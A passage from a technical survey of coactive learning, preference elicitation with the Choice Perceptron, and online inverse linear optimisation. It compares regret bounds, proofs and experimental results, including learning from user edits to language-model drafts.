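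### When average regret can fall faster than 1/√T

Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that no algorithm can improve on $1/\sqrt T$ in general. In their construction, each round has two options, with values $+1$ and $-1$ on a feature used only in that round, and the person prefers whichever one the learner doesn't offer. Each weight in $w^*$ is $\pm1/\sqrt T$, so $w^*$ has length 1 and the learner's regret is $2/\sqrt T$ per round. The person always returns the best option, so $\alpha=1$ and there is no slack. The upper bound for this case is also $2/\sqrt T$.

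This construction needs at least as many features as rounds, since otherwise what the learner finds out in one round would help in another. Shivaswamy and Joachims left open whether a fixed number of features allows lower regret. They proved a rate of $\log(T)/T$ for a second algorithm, which also tracks the directions of past updates. However, the bound applies to a strongly convex loss, such as a squared penalty on the utility gap, and regret itself is linear in the gap. The bound also grows linearly with the number of features and requires feedback without slack. In simulations without noise, the algorithm's ordinary regret appeared to grow logarithmically. With noisy feedback, its advantage almost disappeared on web search and was small on films.

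A more recent algorithm achieves a logarithmic bound on ordinary regret. Sakaue (2026), in *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness*, proves that total regret grows like $d\log T$ if the person always returns the best option. The argument also covers weaker improvements. Let $g_t$ be the person's gain in round $t$ and $G_T$ the sum of the gains. With unit norms and the algorithm's regularisation parameter set to 1, Sakaue's general bound implies

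$$G_T^2\le\Big(1+\sum_{t=1}^T g_t^2\Big)L_T,\qquad L_T=d\,\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{4T}{d}\Big),$$

whatever the person answers. If every gain lies between 0 and 2, then $\sum g_t^2\le 2G_T$, and solving for $G_T$ gives $G_T\le 2L_T+\sqrt{L_T}$. Strictly α-informative feedback meets this condition, since the gains are never negative. It also implies $\alpha R_T\le G_T$, so total regret is at most $(2L_T+\sqrt{L_T})/\alpha$.

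The number of features determines which guarantee is better. These are the approximate numbers of rounds each bound needs to guarantee an average regret of $0.1$, with unit norms and no slack:

| α | Preference Perceptron, any $d$ | Sakaue's algorithm, $d=2$ | Sakaue's algorithm, $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 290 | 12,700 |
| 0.5 | 1,600 | 650 | 28,700 |
| 0.1 | 40,000 | 4,000 | 181,000 |

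### Do clicks really improve a ranking?

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested the assumption on records from an earlier study in which 16 undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions. For each question, the researchers took the first ranking the student saw and moved every result the student clicked to the top, including results clicked after the student reworded the query. Five assessors had ranked the results by relevance, so the researchers could score both rankings with a standard measure that gives more weight to results near the top.

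The ranking built from clicks was better for about 60 percent of the queries and worse for about 10 percent. The score didn't change for the other 30 percent, mostly because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. About a third of the students had unknowingly received Google's top ten results in reverse order, and another third got them with the first two swapped. Clicks still gave accurate preferences in both groups, so the method doesn't depend on the initial ranking being good.

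This is decent evidence that clicks usually indicate an improvement. But the study measured the size of the improvement, not its share of the possible improvement, so it doesn't provide a value for α. It also used the assessors' judgements of relevance in place of the students' own utility.

### Biased clicks and perturbed rankings

People click on results for reasons other than relevance, such as a high position or a catchy title. Even modest errors can keep the Preference Perceptron from converging. Suppose a page has two results, and having the better one on top is worth $g$ more to the searcher. The searcher clicks the lower result 30 percent of the time when it is the better one and 10 percent of the time when it is the worse one. The learner treats a click on the lower result as a request to swap the two, and otherwise does not change its estimate.

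The estimate therefore changes only when a click contradicts it. One correct click puts the better result on top, and one mistaken click takes it off again, however long it has been there. In the long run, the worse result is on top a quarter of the time, since $0.1/(0.1+0.3)=0.25$, and average regret stays at $0.25\,g$. The slack term is also $0.25\,g$. The feedback is 0.3-informative in expectation, with a slack of $0.1\,g$ in the three quarters of rounds when the better result is on top, so the average slack is $0.075\,g$, and dividing it by 0.3 gives $0.25\,g$.

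The cause is that the learner always shows the option it currently ranks highest, so no update can reinforce the current estimate. The proof relies on this property to keep the estimate short, but the same property makes the estimate easy to overturn.

If the learner tosses a coin to decide which result goes on top, clicks on the lower result go to the better one in 15 percent of rounds and the worse one in 5 percent. This holds whatever the current estimate, so correct evidence accumulates. Each result is also on top equally often, which cancels the advantage of position. With only two results, tossing a coin doesn't help overall, because the worse one is on top half the time. In a longer ranking, randomly swapping neighbours moves each result by at most one place and gives the learner a stable estimate for ordering the whole list.

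*Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* (2013) develops this idea of showing people slightly perturbed rankings. It proves bounds on the average regret of the resulting algorithm, which substantially outperformed earlier methods on benchmarks and in a user study on a live search engine.

### Edits to text from language models

When someone edits a draft from a language model, the edited version is probably better than the draft, but it may be far from the best possible text. In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) therefore train the model to prefer the edited version without treating it as ideal. They extend the regret bound to nonlinear models by replacing $2b\|w^*\|\sqrt T$ with the cumulative loss of the algorithm that learns from the pairs of drafts and edits. The new bound guarantees that average regret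 vanishes only if that loss grows more slowly than $T$ and the average slack also vanishes. No comparable formula for the loss is known for large neural networks.

Their experiments replaced the human editor with a second language model already trained on each task. The learner improved even when this editor rewrote only the last five tokens (short pieces of text) of each summary. It also kept improving late in training, when over 35 percent of the edited summaries were worse than the drafts. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 67 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for a model trained on comparisons between pairs of its own drafts. This difference partly reflects the quality of the editor, because the model trained on edits saw text from a model that could already do the task.

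*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares the coactive approach with ordinary supervised training, which imitates the edited text. In their analysis, imitation leaves an error that more data can't remove if people rarely edit a draft all the way to the best version. Learning from preferences avoids this error, but the drafts and edits must cover enough of the possible responses. It also requires the strong assumption that an editor's odds of changing one text into another, relative to the reverse, match the two texts' relative likelihood under the best policy.

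They tested this with a simulated editor that either fixed every fault or only a random selection. The score was the amount of editing that new drafts needed, relative to their length:

| Training method | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
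| Learning from preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As predicted, imitation did worse when the training edits were partial, though on summaries its results varied a lot across the three runs. Training on preferences worked well on emails, but with full edits to summaries it left the model worse than no training. This may be partly because the preference-trained models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The amount of editing is an imperfect substitute for regret, because an editor who leaves faults in place makes a bad draft look good. All the tests, including those of models trained on partial edits, therefore rely on an editor that tries to fix everything.

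## How do the person and the query together set the regret when the person picks from a set?

In coactive learning, α describes how well the person searches beyond the learner's offer. That search is hard for some products, such as custom computers. A buyer may not be able to put together a better computer from compatible parts, but can still say which of three finished ones they prefer. When the person picks from a set like this, the query limits how far they can improve on the learner's suggestions, so α depends on the query as well as the person. Dragone and colleagues designed the Choice Perceptron for this situation.

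The learner starts from $w_1=0$. In each round it offers a set $Q_t$ of $k$ options, the person picks $\bar y_t$, and the learner updates its estimate:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\eta\,\Delta_t,\qquad \Delta_t=\phi(x_t,\bar y_t)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{y\in Q_t,\;y\ne\bar y_t}\phi(x_t,y).$$

The step size $\eta$ is a positive constant. If the learner offers A, B and C and the person picks C, then $\Delta_t=(0.6,\,0.8)-(0.5,\,0.5)=(0.1,\,0.3)$. If the person picks A by mistake, $\Delta_t=(1,\,0)-(0.3,\,0.9)=(0.7,\,-0.9)$, which is a larger step in a bad direction.

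### Why a reasonable user helps on average

A single mistake like this one can mislead the learner, but updates don't mislead it on average if the person is a reasonable user, who is at least as likely to choose an option as any worse one. The gain $\langle w^*,\Delta_t\rangle$ is the utility of the chosen option minus the average utility of the rejected ones, and a positive gain moves the estimate towards the true weights. Dragone and colleagues prove that the expected gain is never negative for a reasonable user.

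Their proof uses Chebyshev's sum inequality. Take two lists of $k$ numbers in the same order, so that larger entries in one line up with larger entries in the other. The average of the products of matching entries is then at least the product of the two averages. A reasonable user's utilities and choice probabilities form two such lists, and the probabilities average $1/k$, so

$$\sum_{y\in Q}P(y\mid Q)\,u(y)\;\ge\;\frac1k\sum_{y\in Q}u(y).$$

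On average, the person's choice is worth at least as much as an option drawn at random from the set. The expected gain is $k/(k-1)$ times the difference between these two averages. For A, B and C at $\lambda=1$, the person's choice is worth 0.826 on average and a random draw 0.8, so the expected gain is about 0.04.

Near-duplicates can break this result. The driver who treats two copies of route B as one might choose from A and both copies at $\lambda=1$. Their choice is then worth 0.71 on average, but a random draw is worth 0.73, so the expected gain is about $-0.035$. The Choice Perceptron's queries exclude options with identical features but allow nearly identical ones.

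### The regret bound

A query is *informative* if its expected gain is positive and *uninformative* if the gain is zero. Under the Luce rule with $\lambda>0$, a query is uninformative only when all its options are equally good. For a person who chooses at random, every query is uninformative.

Three quantities summarise how the person and the queries interact:

- α is the largest constant such that, in every informative round, the expected gain is at least α times the regret of the worst option in the set. (Dragone and colleagues write "smallest", which must be a slip, since any smaller constant would also do.)
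- $M$ is the expected number of uninformative rounds. Dragone and colleagues count only rounds that are certain to be uninformative. That is slightly too few, because the queries depend on the person's earlier, partly random choices.
- β is an upper bound on the average expected value of $\langle w_t,\Delta_t\rangle$, the same gain measured with the learner's estimate in place of the true weights. They adapted it from *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation*.

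β is needed because $\langle w_t,\Delta_t\rangle$, which was never positive in the Preference Perceptron, is positive when the person picks the option that the learner already ranks highest. The estimate then gets longer without changing much in direction. β therefore measures how far the answers merely confirm the estimate. It can be negative if they mostly contradict it.

With these changes, the earlier perceptron proof goes through. The expected squared length of the estimate is at most $2\eta\beta T+4\eta^2R^2T$, where $R$ is the maximum length of a feature vector. Each uninformative round may conceal the largest possible regret, $2R\|w^*\|$. The result is

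$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{R_T}{T}\right]\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{2\beta/\eta+4R^2}\;\|w^*\|}{\alpha\sqrt T}+\frac{2R\,\|w^*\|\,M}{T}.$$

Here $R_T$ is measured from the best option in each set. If the person chooses at random, then $M=T$, and the second term alone equals the largest possible regret.

### How α depends on the query

For a pair of options under the Luce rule, α has a simple formula. Let $\delta$ be the difference in utility between the two options and $r$ the regret of the worse one. The person picks the better option more often than the worse one by a margin of $\tanh(\lambda\delta/2)$, so

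$$\alpha=\frac{\delta\,\tanh(\lambda\delta/2)}{r}.$$

For A and B, $\delta=0.2$ and $r=0.4$. The table also shows how many rounds it would take for the bound to guarantee an average regret of 0.1 if every query had this α. Assuming $\beta=0$, unit norms and no uninformative rounds, this number is $(20/\alpha)^2$.

| Options offered | α at $\lambda=1$ | Rounds | α at $\lambda=10$ | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
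| A and B | 0.05 | 161,000 | 0.38 | 2,760 |
| A and C | 0.20 | 10,300 | 0.96 | 430 |
| A, B and C | 0.10 | 40,500 | 0.64 | 980 |

For the same person, replacing B with C in the query cuts the number of rounds by a factor of 16 at $\lambda=1$ and about 6 at $\lambda=10$. Adding B to the pair A and C lowers α, because the update averages over the rejected options and C beats B by a smaller margin than it beats A.

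A poor query can make the guarantee useless. Suppose the best available option has utility 1 and the learner offers two options worth 0.10 and 0.11. At $\lambda=1$, the expected gain is 0.00005 and the worse option has a regret of 0.9, so α is below 0.0001 and the bound would require about 130 billion rounds. Even if the person never erred, α would be only 0.011 and the bound would still require 3.2 million rounds, because the two options differ so little in utility.

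Queries like this are a real problem only when they are frequent. The analysis can count occasional ones as uninformative and leave them out of α. Their expected gain is still at least zero, so each one adds at most $2/T$ to the bound. Two hundred such queries in a million rounds add at most 0.0004.

### Do α and β stay constant as T grows?

The $1/\sqrt T$ rate requires α not to shrink and β not to grow. If a person chooses from a fixed, finite catalogue and λ is fixed, only finitely many queries are possible, so α can't fall below some positive number, but β grows.

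In the proof, α refers to the worst option in each set. The proof switches to the best option only in its final steps, so the same bound also covers the average regret of the worst option. If the menu is always A, B and C, every query contains an option at least 0.2 worse than C. The bound can therefore never fall below 0.2, even if the learner includes C in every query and has no regret.

β causes this, for example, when the learner offers A and C in every round. Most answers move the estimate in the same direction, so its length grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Each choice of C confirms the estimate more strongly than the last, and β grows in proportion to $T$. $\sqrt\beta$ then cancels the $\sqrt T$ in the denominator.

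With continuous options or changing menus, the learner can keep finding closer competitors, and β may stay small. But as the options approach the best one, a person with finite λ finds them harder to tell apart, which reduces α. Since $\delta$ can't exceed $r$, the formula for pairs implies $\alpha\le\tanh(\lambda r/2)$, which goes to zero with $r$. With $\beta=0$ and no uninformative rounds, the bound can't fall below $2/(\sqrt\lambda\,T^{1/4})$, so halving it takes at least sixteen times as many rounds rather than four. Guaranteeing an average regret of 0.1 with pairs takes at least 160,000 rounds at $\lambda=1$ and about 1,900 at $\lambda=10$, so the more favourable figures in the table describe conditions that can't last long enough.

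Part of this difficulty comes from the definition of α. The proof would also work if α were defined by the regret of the best option in the set. A query containing the best option overall would then satisfy the condition for every α, and the pair A and B would give 0.10 and 0.76 instead of 0.05 and 0.38. This change would not help with two nearly equal poor options or stop β from growing. The $1/\sqrt T$ rate is best read as conditional on a query strategy that keeps α and β steady, which the theorem does not supply.

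### Choosing the options

Dragone and colleagues propose a strategy that aims for a large α and a small β. The first option, $y_1$, is the one the current estimate ranks highest, so an accurate estimate guarantees that the set contains the best option. The remaining options maximise

$$\gamma\sum_{i=2}^{k}\|\phi(y_1)-\phi(y_i)\|_1+(1-\gamma)\sum_{i=2}^{k}\langle w_t,\phi(y_i)\rangle.$$

The first sum favours options with very different features. Such options probably also differ in true utility, so a reasonable user is more likely to pick a good one. The second sum favours options that look nearly as good as $y_1$, so that the answer can't confirm the estimate by much. The learner sets $\gamma=1/t$, so it looks only for different options at first and soon mainly for promising ones. Dragone and colleagues argue that this keeps β constant and $M$ close to zero, but they don't prove it.

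The step size also affects which options the learner picks. The estimate starts at zero, so a larger $\eta$ scales up every later estimate without changing how it ranks the options. If the queries stayed the same, β would grow in proportion to $\eta$ and the bound would not change. But a longer estimate gives more weight to the second sum, which can change the queries. Suppose the estimate is $(0.2,\,0.6)$ and the first option is C. The second option is A while γ is above 1/2 and B once γ falls below that. With a step size ten times smaller, the estimate would be $(0.02,\,0.06)$, and the second option would switch from A to B only when γ falls below 1/11.

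In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) found that γ fell too quickly when they used the Choice Perceptron to learn which explanations of a Sudoku step people find easiest to follow. After a few rounds, the second option was often just the runner-up under the current estimate. It was also often no better than the first option on any feature, so the learner could predict the answer without asking. The problem with such a query appears in β, while α can still be high because the person will usually pick the better option.

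Their replacement, MACHOP, requires the second option to beat the first on at least one feature. It also favours differences on features that seem important or that earlier queries have rarely tested. Both methods were tested on Sudoku in simulations where one answer in ten was wrong. Measured by the simulated person's own weights, the Choice Perceptron's final explanations were on average 200 percent worse than the best ones, and MACHOP's were 40 percent worse. Normalising the features also contributed to the improvement.

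Foschini and colleagues then tested both methods on 30 people, who compared each learned explanation with the shortest one available and could say they had no preference. This table shows how often people preferred the learned explanation.

| Queries answered | Choice Perceptron | MACHOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 25% |
| 30 | 45% | 71% |
| 50 | 39% | 73% |

The Choice Perceptron did slightly worse after 50 queries than after 30, which Foschini and colleagues attribute to too little exploration. The result comes from only one task, but it is useful evidence because the other experiments described here use simulated people.

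### Tests on simulated people

In each of three experiments, Dragone and colleagues simulated twenty users who chose by the Luce rule with $\lambda=1$. They compared the Choice Perceptron mainly with SetMargin, which Teso, Passerini and Viappiani designed for the same kind of problem (*Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning*, 2016). SetMargin has no regret guarantee. It keeps several candidate weight vectors that fit the answers so far but differ as much as possible, and offers the best option under each.

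The first experiment had 256 products, described by four attributes with four values each. When the person chose from pairs, the Choice Perceptron had lower regret than SetMargin, and its regret fell between that of two much slower Bayesian methods. With sets of four, it needed about as many rounds as SetMargin but much less computing time.

In the second experiment, the task was to configure a PC from seven kinds of component, with price as an eighth attribute. For users with uniformly distributed weights, the Choice Perceptron did better than SetMargin with both pairs and sets of three. For users with normally distributed weights, SetMargin caught up after about 80 rounds when the queries were pairs.

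The third experiment was to plan trips among ten cities, using 127 features. Each round had a new context, which was two or three cities that the trip had to include. SetMargin was too slow for this problem, so Dragone and colleagues tested only the Choice Perceptron, over 100 rounds. Sets of three gave clearly lower average regret than pairs. Sets of four did better still for about 40 rounds, then became considerably worse.

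The simulated choices in the first two experiments were much less noisy than one might expect from $\lambda=1$. Following Teso and colleagues, Dragone and colleagues drew each weight uniformly between 1 and 100, or from a normal distribution with mean 25 and standard deviation 8.3, so utilities often differ by tens of points. At $\lambda=1$, a person choosing between two options ten points apart picks the worse one about once in 22,000 choices. For two different products drawn at random from the 256, the error rate is just under 1 percent with uniform weights and just under 3 percent with normal ones. Errors are more frequent when the learner offers options with similar utilities, but these users are still far more consistent than someone with $\lambda=1$ in the running example, who picks A over C 40 percent of the time. These two experiments therefore provide little evidence about people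 who make frequent mistakes. The weights in the trip experiment were much smaller, mostly between $-1$ and 1, so those choices may have been noisier, depending on the scale of the features.

The experiments also don't test the theorem directly. The theorem assumes a constant step size, but from the third round on, the learner set its step size by cross-validation on the answers so far.

### Are larger sets better?

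Part of the advantage of larger sets comes from measuring regret by the best option in the set. Under this measure, adding an option never increases a round's regret, even if the learner finds out nothing from it.

Larger sets can also be more informative. If a person never errs, one choice from four options settles three comparisons. Noise can remove this advantage. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, study a learner that has to find a nearly best option from a fixed list of $n$, when the person follows the Luce rule. "Nearly best" means that the option beats the best one with a probability above $\tfrac12-\epsilon$. To succeed with probability $1-\delta'$, any algorithm needs on the order of

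$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac1{\delta'}$$

rounds in the worst case, whether it offers two options at a time or all $n$. More options compete for a single first place, which cancels the benefit of testing more of them at once. If the person instead ranks their top $m$ options, the number of rounds can fall by a factor of about $m$.

This result treats every option separately, so an answer about one route gives no information about another with similar features. It also concerns the hardest cases, where many options are nearly as good as the best. It is consistent with the finding that sets of three beat pairs for simulated people who rarely err. Rankings do not automatically lead to better guarantees either. Lee, Yi and Oh note in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* that earlier bounds for ranking feedback do not improve as the rankings get longer, and can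 even get worse.

In practice, the person's effort and the computation limit how large the sets can be. Teso and colleagues found that SetMargin needed fewer rounds with larger sets. But when they counted a choice among $k$ options as $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons, pairs were best. They suggest that the person's true effort lies somewhere between the two counts. Dragone and colleagues recommend sets of four or five for simple products and two or three for complicated ones, where a good set is harder to compute and to choose from. They suspected that a time limit on the computation had caused the poor results with four trips, but raising it from 20 to 60 seconds didn't help.

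### Learning less from answers that confirm the estimate

The Choice Perceptron takes a step of the same size whether or not it could have predicted the answer. Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization*, use maximum likelihood instead, which fits the Luce rule for pairs to the answers. Applied one answer at a time, this multiplies the update by

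$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(\langle w_t,\Delta_t\rangle)},$$

the probability that the current estimate gave to the opposite answer. A surprising answer gets nearly a full step and a predictable one almost none. The product of this factor and $\langle w_t,\Delta_t\rangle$ never exceeds 0.28, so confirming answers can't lengthen the estimate faster and faster as they do in the Choice Perceptron.

Defresne and colleagues also changed how the learner selects queries. They train 25 weight vectors from different starting points, which give 25 estimates of each option's utility. They then score the option by a weighted sum of the average and the spread of those estimates, a version of the upper-confidence-bound rule. The learner picks high-scoring options from a pool of 10,000 solutions generated beforehand, so it doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem while the person waits. For routes with 20 stops,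 this reduced the time per query from 52 seconds to 0.004 seconds.

They tested each change separately on PC configuration and on a routing problem with ten stops and five objectives. The figures show how far the final recommendation, made after 100 queries, fell short of the best possible utility, as a percentage of that utility and averaged over 20 simulated people. The likelihood rows are for a version that refits the model to all earlier answers after every query.

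| Query selection | Weight update | PC configuration | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice Perceptron | Perceptron | 6.6% | 2.7% |
| Choice Perceptron | Maximum likelihood | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Upper confidence bound | Perceptron | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Upper confidence bound | Maximum likelihood | 2.2% | 0.5% |

Both changes helped on routing. On PC configuration, neither change helped alone, but together they reduced the loss by two thirds. SetMargin's loss on that task was 4.9 percent. The full method needed 20 queries to bring the average loss on routing below 10 percent, compared with 66 for the Choice Perceptron. On PC configuration, the two methods needed almost the same number of queries (50 and 51).

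The comparison is not entirely fair to the Choice Perceptron, because Defresne and colleagues replaced its step-size adjustment with a fixed value tuned on other simulated people. The simulated people in the routing test gave nearly equal weight to all five objectives, so the results may not apply to someone who cares mainly about one of them. The percentages measure the quality of the final recommendation, not regret during learning. The pool can include solutions that break the problem's constraints, such as computers with incompatible parts. Asking about these may be informative, but a person who wants a computer while the system is still learning can't use them.

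The guarantee for the Choice Perceptron doesn't carry over to the likelihood update, because a reasonable user can move the estimate in the wrong direction on average. Suppose the learner predicts that the person will choose C over A 90 percent of the time, but the person does so only 60 percent of the time. The expected update is $(0.6-0.9)$ times the difference in features between C and A, so the expected gain is $-0.3\times0.4=-0.12$. The update correctly lowers the learner's confidence, but a proof that relies on non-negative expected gains fails.

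## How fast can a learner improve by watching what the person chooses for themselves?

The Choice Perceptron needs good queries because the person can pick only from what the learner shows them. A learner that sees the person choose from everything available doesn't need them. The map service suggests one route, the driver takes any route they like, and the service records it. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical resident who proposes a treatment for each patient and then sees which one the senior physician picks. Gollapudi and colleagues call this setting contextual recommendation. Others call it online inverse linear optimisation, because the learner infers the objective of an optimisation problem from its solutions.

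In each round, the learner offers $y_t$, the option its estimate $w_t$ ranks highest, and then sees the person's own choice $\bar y_t$. The basic theory assumes that the person always takes the best option. The bounds below also assume that $w^*$ and all feature vectors have length at most 1, unless another scale is given.

### Gradient descent and the √T bound

Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider introduced the problem in *Emulating the Expert* (2017) and proved a regret bound of order $\sqrt T$. One of their methods, online gradient descent, makes the same update as the Preference Perceptron from coactive learning, multiplied by a small step size $\eta$. The update is $w_{t+1}=w_t+\eta\,\Delta_t$, where $\Delta_t$ is again the features of the person's choice minus those of the offer.

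The bound follows from tracking the distance to the true weights. Expanding the square gives

$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2=\|w_t-w^*\|^2-2\eta\langle w^*-w_t,\Delta_t\rangle+\eta^2\|\Delta_t\|^2.$$

If the estimate starts at zero, the squared distance starts at no more than 1, and it can't become negative. Since $\|\Delta_t\|^2\le4$, summing over all rounds gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\langle w^*-w_t,\Delta_t\rangle\le\frac{1}{2\eta}+2\eta T,$$

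which equals $2\sqrt T$ for $\eta=1/(2\sqrt T)$. The offer has the highest score under $w_t$, so $\langle w_t,\Delta_t\rangle\le0$. Each term on the left is therefore at least $\langle w^*,\Delta_t\rangle$, the utility by which the person's choice beats the offer, and total regret is at most $2\sqrt T$.

From a zero start, the step size rescales every estimate without changing any offer, and the bound is the same as the perceptron's for $\alpha=1$. (Practical versions also move the estimate back into the set of allowed weights after each step, which can only bring it closer to $w^*$.)

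The term $\eta^2\|\Delta_t\|^2$ prevents this proof from giving a regret bound better than $\sqrt T$. Its size depends on how different the two options are, even when the person hardly cares about the difference.

### Shrinking the region of possible weights

Another approach tracks every weight vector that fits the choices so far. Suppose the driver takes C from a menu of A, B and C. This leaves the 45-degree arc of weights that rank C first. If the driver later takes B from a menu of A and B, the second weight must be at least as large as the first, and the arc shrinks to about 27 degrees.

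With more features, the arc becomes a region in $d$ dimensions, and the learner must choose a point in it as its estimate. Whenever the person rejects the offer, their choice cuts the region along a plane, and the estimate lies either on the plane or in the part that is removed. If the estimate is near the middle, each rejection therefore removes a good part of the region. Algorithms built on this idea are called cutting-plane methods.

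Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021) used the circumcentre of the region and proved a bound of order $d^4\log T$. Gollapudi and colleagues used the centre of gravity, because any plane through that point divides a convex region into two parts of comparable volume. But volume alone isn't a safe measure of progress, because a long, thin region can have almost no volume while weight vectors at its two ends still give very different values to the options on some menu.

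Gollapudi and colleagues solve this by adding a margin of width $1/T$ around the region and using the centre of gravity of the enlarged region. The enlarged region always contains a ball of radius $1/T$, so its volume can't fall below $T^{-d}$ times that of the unit ball. If each large mistake removes a fixed share of the volume, only about $d\log T$ of them can occur. Smaller mistakes each add at most about $1/T$ to the regret, so their total over $T$ rounds is at most a constant. Without the margin, the centre of gravity gives their other regret bound, of order $\exp(d\log d)$, which doesn't depend on $T$.

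These methods are slow because every mistake adds a constraint to the description of the region. Sakaue and colleagues estimate that the centre-of-gravity method takes at least on the order of $d^5T^3$ operations per round. With ten features and a thousand rounds, that is $10^{14}$ operations for each recommendation.

### The online Newton step

Sakaue and colleagues replaced the region with a $d\times d$ matrix that records how much the choices so far have tested each direction. Their algorithm, the online Newton step, takes short steps in well-tested directions and long ones in new directions. Write $q_t=\langle w^*-w_t,\Delta_t\rangle$ for the quantity in the gradient-descent proof, which is at least as large as the round's regret. For a small enough step size, the guarantee of the online Newton step has the form

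$$\sum_{t=1}^T q_t\;\le\;\eta\sum_{t=1}^T q_t^2+\frac{c\,d\ln T}{\eta},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The squared size of $\Delta_t$ has gone, and in its place is $q_t^2$, which becomes small as the estimate improves. With both weight vectors in the unit ball, $q_t$ lies between 0 and 4, so $q_t^2\le4q_t$. Setting $\eta=1/20$ makes the first term on the right at most a fifth of the left side, which leaves a total of at most $25\,c\,d\ln T$.

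Each round takes about $d^2$ operations plus a projection back into the allowed set, no matter how many rounds came before. Sakaue's second-order perceptron, whose bound for weaker feedback was given under coactive learning, needs no projection because rescaling an estimate doesn't change which option it ranks first.

### Bounds that stop growing

Between August and October 2026, four papers removed the dependence on $T$ without paying an exponential price in $d$. Dewasurendra (2026), in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, proved a bound of order $d$ by working at many levels of accuracy at once. At level $j$, the algorithm looks for mistakes that cost around $2^{-j}$. Let $\mathcal N(\epsilon)$ be the number of utility functions needed to approximate every possible one to within $\epsilon$. The total loss is then at most

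$$\sum_{j\ge1}2^{-j}\log_2\mathcal N(2^{-j-1})+2.$$

With $d$ features, $\log_2\mathcal N$ grows only in proportion to $d\cdot j$. Finer levels allow more mistakes, but the regret from each mistake halves from one level to the next, so the sum over levels converges to a multiple of $d$. The drawback is that the number of operations per round is of order $T$ to a power proportional to $d$.

Cai and colleagues obtained a bound of order $d$, using about $d^2$ operations per round, by changing how fast the matrix grows. With a single feature, the matrix is a number $h$, and the proof requires a bound on the sum of $1/h$ over all $T$ rounds. The usual update adds a constant to $h$ each round, so after $t$ rounds $h$ is proportional to $t$, and the sum of $1/t$ grows like $\log T$. Their update instead adds a multiple of $\sqrt h$, which makes $h$ grow like $t^2$, and the sum of $1/t^2$ is finite.

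Their matrix never shrinks, which multiplies their regret bound by $\sqrt d$. Every addition to the matrix increases the distance that the proof assigns between the estimate and $w^*$, so the additions must stay small. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, make much larger additions but cancel each one when the estimate has moved far enough along its direction. Suppose that every answer shows that the estimate's first weight is too low. If the large additions were permanent, each step would be only 8/9 as long as the one before, and with 100 features the estimate would never cover more than 30 percent of the distance to a true weight of 1. With cancellation, their total regret stays below $13\sqrt d$ for any number of rounds.

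Shortly before, Sakaue (2026) had proved a regret bound of order $\sqrt d$ in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*. The algorithm is randomised, its bound on expected regret is $2^{21}\sqrt d$, and no polynomial bound on its running time is known. It also doesn't fix an estimate of the weights before it receives the menu, whereas the algorithms of Cai and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues do.

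Most of these bounds have explicit constants, so we can compare them directly. These are the ceilings on total regret with ten features:

| Method | 100 rounds | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Second-order perceptron (Sakaue) | 80 | 175 | 269 |
| Cai and colleagues | 208 | 208 | 208 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Gradient descent has the lowest regret bound for about the first 400 rounds, and a person may never give a recommender more answers than that. In later rounds, the bound of Gupta and colleagues is the lowest. These are worst-case bounds, and neither Cai and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues test their algorithms on people or data.

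Both proofs are also very new, and AI systems found them. Cai and colleagues used a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gupta and colleagues used one built on Gemini 4. The researchers checked the arguments themselves, and Gupta and colleagues report formally verifying their results in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

### Order d or order √d?

The bound of $13\sqrt d$ is consistent with the 2025 proof by Sakaue and colleagues that regret must grow at least in proportion to $d$, because the two bounds use different units.

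The hard case takes $d$ rounds. In round $i$, the menu has two options, with values $+1$ and $-1$ on feature $i$ and zero on everything else. Suppose a coin toss decides the sign of each weight. Earlier choices reveal nothing about feature $i$, so the learner picks the worse option half the time and then loses $2|w^*_i|$. Its expected total loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^d|w^*_i|.$$

If every weight is $+1$ or $-1$, this sum is $d$, but the weight vector has length $\sqrt d$. Scaling the vector to length 1 makes each weight $\pm1/\sqrt d$ and the sum $\sqrt d$. If each weight can instead be anywhere from $-1$ to $1$, the bound of Gupta and colleagues grows from $13\sqrt d$ to $13d$. The upper and lower bounds have the same order under either scaling.

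The hard case is essentially the construction that Shivaswamy and Joachims used for coactive learning, except that it stops when the features run out.

Cai and colleagues point out that more detailed feedback wouldn't help much here. In the geometric version of the problem they analyse, even a learner that is told the exact size of each mistake afterwards can't guarantee total regret below $\sqrt d$, because it has to guess each weight's sign before receiving any information about that weight. But the relevant $d$ can be smaller than the number of listed features. If the available options differ in only $k$ independent directions, a variant of their algorithm has regret of order $k$ and doesn't need $k$ to be specified in advance.

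### When the person's own choices fall short

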